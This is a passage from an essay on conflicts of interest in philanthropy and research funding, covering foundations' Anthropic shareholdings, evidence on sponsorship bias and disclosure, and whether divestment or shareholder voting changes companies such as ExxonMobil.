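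Outsiders cannot easily check whether Omidyar avoids funding critics of companies he owns shares in. Omidyar Network Fund's *Return of Private Foundation*, the 2024 tax return of his grant-making foundation, reports $170.7 million of publicly traded shares as a single line, so readers cannot tell whether the foundation owns shares in Google, for example.

A donor can also limit criticism by funding only the milder kind. *A Tech Billionaire Takes on... Tech* (2018), an article in Inside Philanthropy, noted that few philanthropists were backing more radical projects such as Open Markets, an anti-monopoly group that wanted regulators to restructure Facebook. Some donors later funded such groups. In 2024 the Omidyar Network Fund gave $300,000 to Open Markets, half of it for work on AI, and $350,000 to the American Economic Liberties Project, another anti-monopoly group.

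But a small circle of people still makes many of these decisions. Marta Tellado was running Consumer Reports when it received new money for its digital work (Consumer Reports, 2021). By 2024 she was also a director of the Omidyar Network Fund, which gave Consumer Reports $250,000 that year. The sum is modest and she may have stayed out of the decision, but groups without such connections could reasonably wonder how to get their proposals considered.

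### The Anthropic shares

Three of the Anti-Monopoly Fund's donors have also invested in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The AI critics they fund might want to criticise that company. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Ford committed $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million, for just under 250,000 shares in total. That is about $30 a share, so the 50,000 shares must be Omidyar Network's alone.

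Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar Network's chief executive, praised Anthropic's commitment to transparency, accountability and safety. After the boardroom crisis at OpenAI in 2023, his organisation hoped that "mission-aligned investors" would help protect Anthropic's priorities. Kubzansky mainly asked that workers have a say when their employers start using AI. Roy Swan, who runs Ford's mission investments, said that foundations bring an objective viewpoint because they invest only to serve their mission.

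The foundations got no special rights in return. Their $7.5 million was less than 1% of FTX's $884 million sale, and Kubzansky said they were "under no illusions" about their influence. All three acknowledged that their names could make Anthropic look more responsible than it was, and said they were prepared to sell if it failed to live up to its values. That precaution is sensible, but they did not say what would count as failure.

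Neither the announcement nor ImpactAlpha's interviews mention a rule to stop the shares from affecting grants. Omidyar Network's approach is the opposite of the Gates Foundation's separation policy. Kubzansky described his organisation as managing "both our grants and our capital for social good", and he is also chief executive of the fund that makes the grants.

In the year of the purchase, that fund gave $300,000 each to Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and $150,000 to AI Now, three research groups that have criticised AI companies. It also gave the Associated Press $250,000 to report on the effects of generative AI. There is less evidence on Ford, though ImpactAlpha says Ford had supported a manifesto for responsible AI.

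Omidyar's grants are good evidence that owning Anthropic shares did not stop him from paying critics of the AI industry. They are weaker evidence that he would pay critics of Anthropic itself, because a group can attack the industry for years without singling out that company. A better test would be whether the fund renewed its support for a grantee that campaigned against Anthropic in particular.

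Omidyar's Anthropic shares could be held by his fund or by the separate company he also invests through. The fund's tax return does not name Anthropic, but it lists $17.7 million of unspecified "mission-related investments."

The conflict of interest may have grown since 2024. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. If the foundations kept their shares and the price rose a hundredfold, Ford's stake would be worth $500 million, or about 3% of the $16 billion it had in 2024. Nathan Cummings's would be worth $100 million, a large sum for a foundation that had about $450 million in 2018. A holding too small to matter when the trustees bought it can become a serious conflict without anyone making a new decision.

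### New America and Google

Tech companies have also funded organisations that employ their critics. Google donated to New America, a Washington think tank where Barry Lynn ran Open Markets before it became independent. In 2017 Lynn publicly welcomed a $2.7 billion European antitrust fine against Google. Lynn says Eric Schmidt, then chair of Google's parent company, complained to Anne-Marie Slaughter, the head of New America. Lynn and his team had to leave soon afterwards. Slaughter denies that Lynn's statement was the reason and says he was not collegial.

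The timing fits Lynn's account but does not disprove Slaughter's. Both could be partly right, since someone who keeps antagonising a donor can easily seem uncollegial to the person who has to raise the money. Other researchers at New America might have become more cautious either way, because they could see what had happened to Lynn but not why.

Joan Donovan, who studies disinformation, later made a similar accusation against Harvard. According to testimony to Canada's Parliament published on openparliament.ca, she filed a complaint saying Harvard retaliated against her after it received about $500 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and his wife. Harvard has denied that the donation affected how it treated her.

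### The comparison with Big Tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that technology companies' support for universities works much as tobacco money once did. It suggests that this support could improve the companies' image, influence what universities do, shape the questions researchers ask, and help the companies identify friendly academics. It does not claim that the technology companies intended these effects. Researchers know what tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced those companies to release their documents.

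Some of their comparisons are closer than others. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after the faculty's students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. For technology companies, one of their main examples comes from leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". This is disturbing, but Google was instructing its own employees, not threatening to withdraw a university's grant.

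They also counted how many academics had taken the companies' money. They searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track computer science researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for funding from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Forty-nine of these researchers had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

Of the 33 out of 49 whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, the number with a tie rose to 32.

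The other 16 researchers had not published enough information to show whether they had received a company grant or award. If none had, the proportion would be 39% instead of 58%, and if all had, it would be 71%. The count also treats a small award from ten years earlier the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that the four elite universities it covers may attract more company money than others.

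By their own figures, among everyone in the four departments who worked on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is also 58%. This makes it less likely that the companies were singling out ethicists to influence, but funding ethicists along with everyone else could still do harm.

Above all, the count cannot show that the money changed anyone's work. Showing that would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers studied and concluded. Abdalla and Abdalla thought the influence could be unconscious, which is plausible, but a list of grants cannot confirm it.

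The count ended before Anthropic existed, and the amounts of money have since changed enormously. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the rise of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is nearly a thousand times what the Omidyar Network Fund gave away in 2024. If even a small part of it goes to research on AI companies, academics in the field may find it hard to avoid money that came from the companies they study.

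### Who owns the shares, and who else pays

One of the two main differences between these cases is whether the donor still owns shares in the companies under criticism. If Hughes had sold all his Facebook stock, as he says, he had no more to lose from a break-up of the company than any other investor. Google was in the opposite position at New America, because Lynn wanted regulators to act against Google itself. The foundations that bought Anthropic shares are in between, and those that keep them will move closer to Google's position if the share price rises.

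It also matters whether the grantee could manage without that donor. Open Markets survived leaving New America because the Nathan Cummings Foundation and a few others were willing to support it. Ford and Omidyar Network each gave a tenth of the Anti-Monopoly Fund's initial money, so neither could have closed it by pulling out. The Markup got most of its launch money from Newmark, so it would have been much more vulnerable if he had disliked a story.

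A foundation that wants to keep its Anthropic shares could therefore still fund critics of the company fairly safely if it provided only a small part of each group's budget and committed several years of funding in advance.

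## Does a funder's interest change what researchers find and study?

Limiting a grantee's reliance on one donor only helps if the donor's financial interest can affect the grantee's work. People who refused Philip Morris's money were sure it could, but the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and GambleAware both said they had kept their work independent of the companies that paid for it.

A funder's interest could affect research in two ways. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of a study's findings to favour the funder's interest. The agenda effect is a funder's influence on which questions researchers study.

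### Sponsorship bias in medicine and tobacco

The best evidence on sponsorship bias comes from research on drugs and medical devices. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were more likely to find that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51).

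A risk ratio divides one percentage by another. If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-sponsored studies did.

Part of this gap could be innocent, because companies may mostly test drugs they have good reason to think will work. But the conclusions of company-sponsored studies also agreed with the studies' own results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers), which the quality of the drug can't explain. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

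The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They also more often reported satisfactory blinding, meaning that people in the trial did not know who was getting which treatment. So a reader who checked each trial's methods in the usual way would probably not notice the bias.

The gap was much larger in tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88 times as high for authors with tobacco industry ties as for other authors. A BMJ news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, described the authors with ties as "88 times more likely" to reach that conclusion, which confuses odds with probability.

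An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If 10% of independent reviews called passive smoking harmless, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 88 gives odds of 88 to 9, or about 91%, so industry-linked reviews would be about nine times as likely as independent ones to call it harmless.

Mistaking an odds ratio for a ratio of percentages can also make a small gap look large. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials funded by industry and other sources. The odds ratio is 2.9, but 92% is only 1.15 times 80%.

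Reviews may show more bias than trials because reviewers have more freedom to decide which studies to trust. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. It found favourable results in three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies, but in only one of the 23 with no known industry sponsor. The size of that gap is very uncertain because sweetener companies sponsored only four reviews.

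### Why gambling studies show no gap

Researchers who compared gambling studies by funder found little or no difference. The largest comparison covered 720 studies published between 2008 and 2018. *Treatment of harmful gambling* reports that the comparison found industry-funded studies no more likely than others to confirm, partly confirm or reject their hypotheses. Lotteries and other gambling organisations paid for this work. That is no reason to reject it, because other researchers can repeat the count, and someone without such funding should. An earlier comparison found no difference in methods, but its 29 studies were too few to detect a modest effect.

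Gambling companies may leave researchers' results alone. Industry-funded experiments were also more likely to include a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs. Researchers who expect suspicion may take extra care.

However, whether a study confirms its hypothesis is a poor measure of whether it helps the industry. One study might confirm that warning messages help gamblers control themselves, and another that fast slot machines cause addiction. A casino would much rather fund the first. In a drug trial, by contrast, the result the sponsor wants is usually obvious.

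Studies that count as independent may also reflect the industry's priorities. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* looked at who paid for 78 articles on safer gambling products. Government agencies funded 31, but gambling revenue supports the agencies that funded eight of those. Another 20 gave too little information to tell.

*Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health*, a review of earlier reviews, found none that directly measured how gambling policies affect mental health. The gambling reviews it did find used indirect measures, and all had links to the industry. It attributes the field's narrow focus on individual gamblers, rather than products, to more than 40 years of industry funding. If that is right, industry money could have influenced both groups in the comparison of 720 studies. The comparison would then find no difference between them, just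 as it would if neither group were biased.

### How a funder's interest affects honest research

An honest and competent study can still serve its sponsor, whose influence often begins with the choice of question. Of the research projects that food companies sponsored, 40% were about lack of physical activity and 10% were about highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Exercise does affect obesity, but studying it doesn't show how the companies' own products affect it.

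Funders also choose the researchers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can pick scientists whose sincere views and usual methods already suit it, and then leave them alone. Those scientists publish more and get promoted, so their approach spreads even if nobody changes their mind or hides a result.

A study's design can also favour the sponsor. In most industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview, the comparison group received a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose. A new drug can do well in such a trial even if a competitor's older drug works better.

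Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In a study of whether its platform improved well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. A collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of outcomes it measured. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that was not significant after the correction but would have been under the looser standard. The contrast shows how much the choice of standard can matter, but it does not prove that anyone chose the standards to suit Meta, because the correction was good practice and the studies were different.

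A company can also leave unwelcome results unpublished. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. Meta has said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Outsiders can't count the studies that companies never release, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

The mismatch between results and conclusions in drug studies suggests that sponsors may also influence how conclusions are worded. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, an analysis of industry-funded research on second-hand smoke, recommends that journals require authors to disclose both their funding and any role the sponsor had in preparing and revising the paper.

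Finally, researchers may censor themselves without being told to, for example by dropping a proposal that might offend a funder. The evidence for this is mostly what researchers say about their field. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* reports alcohol researchers' opinions on subtle funding effects, but cautions that these are not measurements. Interviews could also understate the problem, because people may not notice what influences their own choices.

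### Why checking each study misses the agenda effect

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney (2018) reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas across fields. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and found that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Seven others used internal company documents, and ten used surveys and interviews. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, however, cites several authors who concluded that commercial ties had not significantly skewed academic agendas.

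Suppose a soft-drink company pays for 40 studies of exercise and ten of sugar, and all 50 are correct. Each would pass peer review, and other scientists could replicate it. A health minister who read all of them would still know much more about exercise than about sugar, and might reasonably decide that an exercise campaign had better evidence behind it than a sugar tax.

Detecting this means comparing the questions the company funded with those a disinterested funder would have chosen, which is difficult because experts disagree about which questions matter most. GREO's *Systems of funding for gambling research*, summarising the interviews in *Fair Game*, notes that every funder has priorities and none is neutral.

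Governments and campaigners have agendas too, as defenders of industry funding can fairly say. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* replies that sponsorship amplifies one set of interests across many researchers. An industry's priorities affect everyone who applies for its money, so they spread more widely than a scientist's pet theory, which mostly affects her own papers. The concern is therefore greatest when one funder, or several with the same interest, pays for much of a field.

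Most of this evidence is about companies that sponsor research in which they have a direct commercial interest, and very little is about foundations that merely hold shares. A drug company keeps the profit from a favourable trial, while a foundation with 1% of the company's shares gets 1% of any rise in its value. The drug company may also design the trial, control the data and help write the paper, which foundations seldom do. The 1.27 ratio from drug studies therefore does not apply to a foundation's grants, for which the ratio is probably lower.

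But foundations choose questions and grantees, and applicants try to guess what the funder wants. Even with a separation policy, a foundation's trustees may know what it owns. Influence over what gets studied is therefore the more plausible risk, though nobody seems to have measured whether owning shares changes which grants a foundation makes.

### Research on social media and AI

Recent studies of technology research have mostly counted financial ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% of the papers had an author who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period that the journal's disclosure rules cover. Only 20% of the papers disclosed any tie.

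Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. In the other three topics, including mental health, ties were about as common as in the whole sample. This pattern fits the idea that companies prefer research that blames users, but it doesn't show that funding caused the differences. Misinformation researchers may need more help from the companies, or companies may choose people who already study users. The data also leave out share ownership, which the researchers could not detect from public records.

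The largest recent study of AI research, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences and identifies funders from the papers' acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes leave funders out and often don't count free computing power as funding.

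Between 2018 and 2022, the typical industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Industry-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. That difference is too small to suggest that industry funding has much effect on what researchers study, but categories as broad as "computer vision" would hide a preference for harmless questions over awkward ones.

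Neither study tested whether industry money led researchers to friendlier conclusions. Like the earlier count of AI ethics researchers with company funding, they show only how common the ties are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. This was a serious omission in an article about regulation, but it is a single case, reported in a paper that argues against the article's approach.

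### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, and researchers have tested it more than any other. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which disclosure made advice worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the method, in which 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a short distance, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned money for guessing accurately.

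The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned money when the estimators were accurate suggested $16.48. Advisers who earned more when estimators guessed high suggested $20.16 if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and $24.16 if they did. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel less guilty, since they had given fair warning. They may also have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice.

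Sunita Sah successfully replicated a later version of the experiment, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). But like the original, her study found little or no effect on the people who received the advice. So the evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that it leaves the people they advise worse off.

Disclosure worked much better when advisers could refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between earning money for accurate estimates and earning more for high ones. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. The share of people who then made an accurate estimate rose from 14% to 35%. A foundation that can sell its shares is in a similar position, so having to publish its holdings might persuade it to sell the most embarrassing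 ones. Disclosure would probably help less with a conflict the foundation cannot or will not give up.

The results of several other experiments support disclosure, but *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when advisers were lying. Real bias is often unintentional and hard to prove, such as when a foundation turns down a grant application.

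Evidence on disclosure from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports that a Massachusetts law on disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A US federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

Disclosure also depends on people following the rules. Of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. A clearer form might help. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist covering company funding, free computing power, personal shareholdings and links to any organisation with a financial interest in language models. Read literally, that wording would include a foundation that owns AI shares, although all the checklist's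 examples are companies.

### Other safeguards

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, so that researchers can't quietly change the question or drop a bad result. In psychology, researchers confirmed their first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers, but in only 44% of papers that journals had accepted based on their plans. Some of that gap may exist because researchers chose to have their riskier ideas accepted this way.

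There is less evidence that publishing study plans removes sponsorship bias. Among the most-cited industry-funded trials, 90% of those with a full protocol available favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one. A company can also try several designs in private before it registers the one it likes. Publishing plans doesn't address the agenda effect either, because a funder can still choose the wrong question to study.

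An independent grant committee could address that problem by choosing the research questions itself. The evidence on committees is mostly interviews and criticism, rather than comparisons of what different committees fund. People interviewed for *Fair Game* thought the gambling industry kept some influence over its donations even when another body distributed them. *Industry interests in gambling research* reports criticism that such arrangements protect the industry more than the research. It also notes that a British body that set research priorities included people who had benefited from industry funding.

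It may be hard to find committee members without such ties. In the social media study, 34% of the academic editors had links to the companies, as did about 30% of the peer reviewers whose names were public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors had disclosed conflicts of interest, used reviewers with no financial stake in its recommendations. RAND, the research organisation running the review, told the reviewers about the conflicts and asked whether the recommendations favoured the authors' interests. This was a sensible use of disclosure because the reviewers had the time and expertise to act on it. But they reviewed a finished paper, and a foundation would need the same scrutiny of the proposals it rejected.

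Pooling several donors' money prevents any one of them from punishing a grantee, but it does not remove an interest they all share. If ten donors own stock in the same AI company, they will still have a reason to protect it when they control a fund together. The case for pooled funds rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence. Britain's gambling levy could provide a test, but it is too new to show whether researchers now study different questions.

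Caps on any one donor's share have the same weakness. A laboratory that took 5% of its budget from each of ten technology companies would satisfy a 5% cap and still depend on the industry for half its money. Adams and Rossen suggested thresholds of 5% and 10% as illustrations. A cap would matter most to the people who rely most on companies. In the social media study, 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of all the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

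## Does it matter which shares a foundation holds?

A foundation could make unbiased grants and still help a harmful company by owning part of it. But if it sold its shares, it could lose a chance to change the company. Which is the bigger worry depends on whether a company is affected by who owns its shares.

### How selling could hurt a company

When a foundation sells shares, another investor pays for them and the company's bank balance stays the same. Sales can still hurt the company indirectly if many owners sell at once, because they have to accept a lower price to attract buyers. The company then gets less money for any new shares it issues. This raises its cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors, so some projects are no longer worth doing.

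Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The impact of impact investing*, worked out how large this effect is likely to be. Its size depends mainly on how much of the market's money belongs to investors who avoid the targeted companies, how much of the economy those companies make up, and how closely the companies' returns follow the rest of the market. The last factor matters because other investors will readily hold more of a share that behaves much like the ones they already own.

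The effect they found was tiny. In an interview titled *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, published by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jonathan Berk put the rise in the cost of capital at 0.35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $35,000 a year on a $1 billion project. Using a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors, he got 8 basis points, or $800,000 a year. Neither increase would stop an oil company from drilling. To raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, at least 86% of investors would have to hold shares only in clean companies.

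Berk and van Binsbergen also found that joining or leaving a leading American index of socially responsible firms had no detectable effect on a company's cost of capital.

Some other research suggests that ownership matters more than this. Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) cites a finding that joining the S&P 500, which many funds track, can raise a company's share price by up to 3%. It also cites evidence that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares have earned more than comparable ones. Pension funds and similar institutions hold fewer of these shares, so decades of avoidance may have made them cheap. But the higher returns could also be a reward for extra risk, and if avoidance is the reason, the investors who avoided these shares have missed out on those returns.

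An older model that Roth Tran discusses is more favourable to divestment. In that model, a polluting company cleans up once investors who object to pollution account for at least 20% of the money invested in it. Across the whole American stock market in 2015, reaching that threshold would have required about $5 trillion committed to divestment. The 98 foundations with known assets that had pledged to sell their fossil-fuel shares had average assets of $116 million, or about $11 billion in total.

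These figures mostly concern large listed companies that can pay for new projects out of profits. Roth Tran cites evidence that the share price affects investment more at companies that depend on selling new shares. Someone who buys those new shares directly also gives the company money.

### The boycott of South Africa

Economists have studied the campaign to divest from companies that did business in apartheid South Africa more than any other divestment campaign. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked at whether share prices moved when legislators or shareholders put pressure on these companies, or when companies announced that they were leaving. They found little discernible effect, which they attributed to South Africa being only a small part of the companies' business.

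According to Roth Tran's review, they did find a significant fall after the first in a series of announcements by pension funds, but not after the later ones. Other researchers disagree about whether share prices rose or fell when companies said they would leave South Africa. One study found a rise and another found a fall, but when two economists repeated the second study, the falls were small and statistically insignificant.

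The best evidence that the boycott had hurt share prices is that when Nelson Mandela called for it to stop, shares in companies that had stayed in South Africa made unusual gains, and institutions bought more of them. But Mandela was also ending other kinds of pressure on these companies, so the gains can't all be credited to investors coming back.

The South African result may not apply to an oil or tobacco company, because a campaign against such a company threatens its whole business. The result also doesn't measure political effects. A boycott could persuade voters and legislators to act even if it hardly moves a share price, and many campaigners hope for this. Students who wanted Harvard to sell its fossil-fuel shares wrote that they did not expect to hurt the companies financially, and called divestment "a moral and political strategy". Stigma could also make it harder for a company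 to recruit staff.

The political effects of selling shares are much harder to measure than share prices, but they require the seller to explain why it sold, as the Rockefeller Brothers Fund did and the Gates Foundation Trust did not. Roth Tran thinks the Rockefeller decision was powerful because it encouraged others to follow.

Whether a public gesture is worth making depends partly on who makes it. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (2026) that universities should promise never to divest, because selling shares is unlikely to do any good and makes the endowment harder to manage. Their argument draws on a view of what universities are for, so it applies less well to a foundation that exists to fight smoking.

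### Keeping the shares and voting

Berk advises investors who want to change a company to keep their shares and use their votes. In *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) reach a similar conclusion with a model in which some investors care at least a little about other people.

In their model, if 10% of investors sell their shares in polluting companies, fewer than 10% of the companies become clean, because the lower share price attracts investors who don't care about pollution. Voting works better than divestment because a shareholder with a small stake has very little to lose from a reform. Suppose a reform would cost a company $1 billion and spare the public $3 billion of harm, for a net benefit of $2 billion. A shareholder who gives the public's interests 1% of the weight of her own values that benefit at $20 million. If she owns a millionth of the company, the reform costs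 her $1,000, so she votes for it. She would vote against it if she owned more than 2%, because her share of the cost would then exceed $20 million.

A foundation with a small stake in a company has good reasons to vote for reform but hardly any votes, while one that depends on a single company, as the Kellogg Foundation did, has many votes but a strong financial reason to oppose reform.

The model assumes that shareholders vote as though their own vote would decide the result. Broccardo and colleagues show that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, but that selling works better if most are purely selfish. They also accept that selling is better at changing people's values. Voting can't work where one person holds a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook.

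A foundation does not need a large stake to use this method. When Roth Tran wrote, anyone who had owned $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could put a proposal to all its shareholders. So even if voting is worthwhile, it justifies keeping only a few shares, not $500 million worth.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In 2021 a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 defeated ExxonMobil's management in a shareholder vote, which members of the Rockefeller family had failed to do for more than a decade. The fund had about $250 million in assets and owned 0.02% of the company. It nominated four directors and won three seats, a quarter of the board (Ball, Miller and Westcott, *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, 2021).

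Engine No. 1's argument was mainly about money. ExxonMobil had earned poor returns for years, and Engine No. 1 said the directors lacked experience in energy and were too slow to prepare for lower demand for oil. The voting adviser ISS noted that this was the first such contest at a large American company to focus on the shift away from fossil fuels, but it thought the core of the case was the company's performance.

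Engine No. 1 succeeded only because much larger shareholders agreed that a change would be good for their investment. BlackRock voted for all three winners, while Vanguard and State Street each voted for two of them. The narrowest winner, Alexander Karsner, finished about 73 million votes ahead of the company's best-placed losing candidate. BlackRock owned about 283 million shares, so he would have lost without its support.

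ExxonMobil made some concessions before the vote. Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, said a year later in a Q&A with Inside Climate News that the company had begun to disclose the emissions from burning its products, set more ambitious targets for its own emissions, and dropped a plan to increase production by 25%. He called the first two "low-hanging fruit" and said it was too soon to judge the campaign.

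The promise about production did not last. Oil prices rose, and in May 2024 ExxonMobil completed a $60 billion purchase of Pioneer, a rival in the Permian Basin of Texas. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) reports that the three new directors went along with the deal. According to the report, the company's Permian output rose from about 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the vote to 1.3 million after the purchase. ExxonMobil (2025) plans to reach about 2.5 million by 2030, out of a companywide total of 5.5 million.

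ExxonMobil's planned spending on cleaner technology did grow. During the campaign, the company's annual report for 2020 included a plan to put $3 billion over five years into hydrogen and carbon capture, or 2.4% of its capital spending, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). AFP's *ExxonMobil slows low-carbon investment push through 2030* (2025) reports that the company now plans about $20 billion of "lower-emission investments" between 2025 and 2030, down from the $30 billion it forecast a year earlier. The newer plan covers more kinds of project than the $3 billion one did. ExxonMobil also expects to meet all its 2030 targets for emissions intensity in 2026. Those targets limit emissions per unit of output, so total emissions can still rise as output grows, and they leave out the much larger emissions from customers burning the fuel.

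People who follow ExxonMobil disagree about how much the new directors changed it. Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned about climate change, told Sustainable Investor that they had made a material difference at a company that had refused for 20 years to set even a simple emissions target. Andrew Behar of the shareholder group As You Sow saw no "discernible difference" in how the company dealt with climate change. Both could be right, since Logan was comparing ExxonMobil with its own past.

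The growth in Texas is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Penner said during the campaign that most of ExxonMobil's Permian projects were fairly good, because they start quickly and don't last long. He objected to projects that need decades of demand, such as liquefied natural gas in Mozambique. But the company's latest plan still lists new gas projects there among its sources of growth after 2030, so the campaign seems to be falling short of his standard too.

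Engine No. 1 has moved closer to the industry. In January 2025 it joined Chevron and GE Vernova to build gas-fired power plants for data centres (Chapman, 2025, *Chevron will help build power plants to tackle the 'biggest energy challenge'*). This is unsurprising for a fund that exists to make money. A reformer that wins with the help of profit-seeking investors can expect to lose them when the harmful activity becomes more profitable.

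### Holding more of the industry you oppose

Roth Tran, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, drew a different lesson from the criticism of the Gates Foundation's investments. She thought some foundations should buy extra shares in the companies they oppose. She calls this mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when a foundation's grants are needed most. If a tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, for example, its shares go up, and an anti-smoking foundation that owns them has more money to fight back. If the company collapses, the shares lose their value, but the foundation no longer needs that money to fight the company.

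Bill Gates sold his oil shares partly because he didn't want to profit if efforts to develop clean energy failed. Roth Tran would answer that a climate foundation could do the most with the profit if those efforts failed.

In Roth Tran's model, moving money from one investment to another has two effects on how much good a foundation can expect to do. The first is the difference in average returns, multiplied by the average value of a dollar of grants. The second is the covariance between the difference in returns and the value of a dollar of grants, which is positive if the new investment tends to beat the old one when grants are worth more. The second effect doesn't matter to ordinary investors, who diversify to get rid of the risks peculiar to one company, but a foundation may want more of a risk that matches its mission.

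A simple example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose an industry is equally likely to boom or go bust. A dollar of grants does three units of good in a boom, when there is more harm to prevent, and one unit in a bust. The foundation invests a dollar in either an industry share or a diversified fund, then spends whatever the investment is worth on grants.

| | Boom | Bust | Average |
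|---|---|---|---|
| Industry share: dollars to spend | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Industry share: units of good | 5.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Diversified fund: dollars to spend | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Diversified fund: units of good | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Both investments earn the same on average, but the industry share does about a third more good, a gain of 0.7 units. The gain comes entirely from covariance, because the share pays out when grants work best.

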